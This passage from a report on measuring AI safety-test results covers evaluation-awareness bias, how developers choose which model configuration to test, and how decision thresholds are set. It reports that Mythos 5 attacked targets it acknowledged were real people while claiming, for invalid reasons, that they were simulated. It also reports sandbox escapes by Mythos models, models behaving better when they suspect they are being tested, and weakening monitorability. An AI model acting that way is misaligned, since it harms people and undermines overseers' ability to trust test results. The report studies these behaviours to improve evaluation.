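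Tests can also overstate the harm a model would do in use, since a model may do more harm when it believes its targets are imaginary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Harmful behaviour in a test therefore deserves more weight than its absence, since a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

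So a team should spend part of its budget on measuring the bias. It could run the same scenarios with and without signs that they are a test, then calculate the difference in each model's rates. For rates like Fable 5.2's, estimating that difference to within 2 points takes about 2,800 runs in each condition. Once δ is below the likely bias, these runs are more useful than further runs of the original test.

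The estimate covers only the signs the team thought to vary, and it may not apply to the next model. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to a sentence that drastically changed Fable 5.2's behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

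### How developers choose what to test

There appears to be no published case of a developer or institute using an indifference-zone procedure to find its most dangerous model or configuration. The nearest example is Neuhof and Benjamini's 2-point margin on MMLU, which measures how much models know rather than how much harm they do.

Developers mostly choose which version of a model to test by reasoning about which should be most harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of the model as an agent without the public version's extra safeguards. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant, which has reduced safety training and is less likely to refuse. AISI's testers ran Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled. If safeguards can only reduce harm, the version without them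 is the most harmful, and the evaluator can select it without any runs.

The same reasoning leads developers to concentrate on their most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, which its Opus and Mythos models set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its discussion of misalignment on Mythos 5 and a second model, "Model 2", and covers other models separately. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

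Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two configurations. Fable 5 was released generally, with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic knew which configuration had fewer safeguards, so it didn't need statistical selection to decide which one to restrict.

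This reasoning works for harms that depend mainly on capability, such as help with a cyberattack. It is less reliable for a model's own tendency to misbehave. Mythos 5.2 is more advanced than Mythos 5 but went outside the sandbox far less often. A model with reduced safety training may also behave too differently from the released version to be a good guide to it. When it isn't obvious which of several prompts, sets of tools or training checkpoints is the most dangerous, the team has to measure them, and a selection procedure would be useful.

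Reports on safety tests also leave room for judgement about which differences matter. The system card for Opus 5.5 says its election-integrity results were slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error. The margin of error is how precisely the test measured the difference, whereas δ is how large a difference must be to matter. With few runs, even a dangerous increase can fall within the margin of error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that decisions about whether a model has crossed one of Anthropic's risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes", though most of them turn out well. Mowshowitz also wants to know what result on the biological tests would have triggered the next threshold.

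Setting δ, α and the limit before testing would answer that kind of question in advance. AISI has not made such a rule compulsory. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says that it wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.
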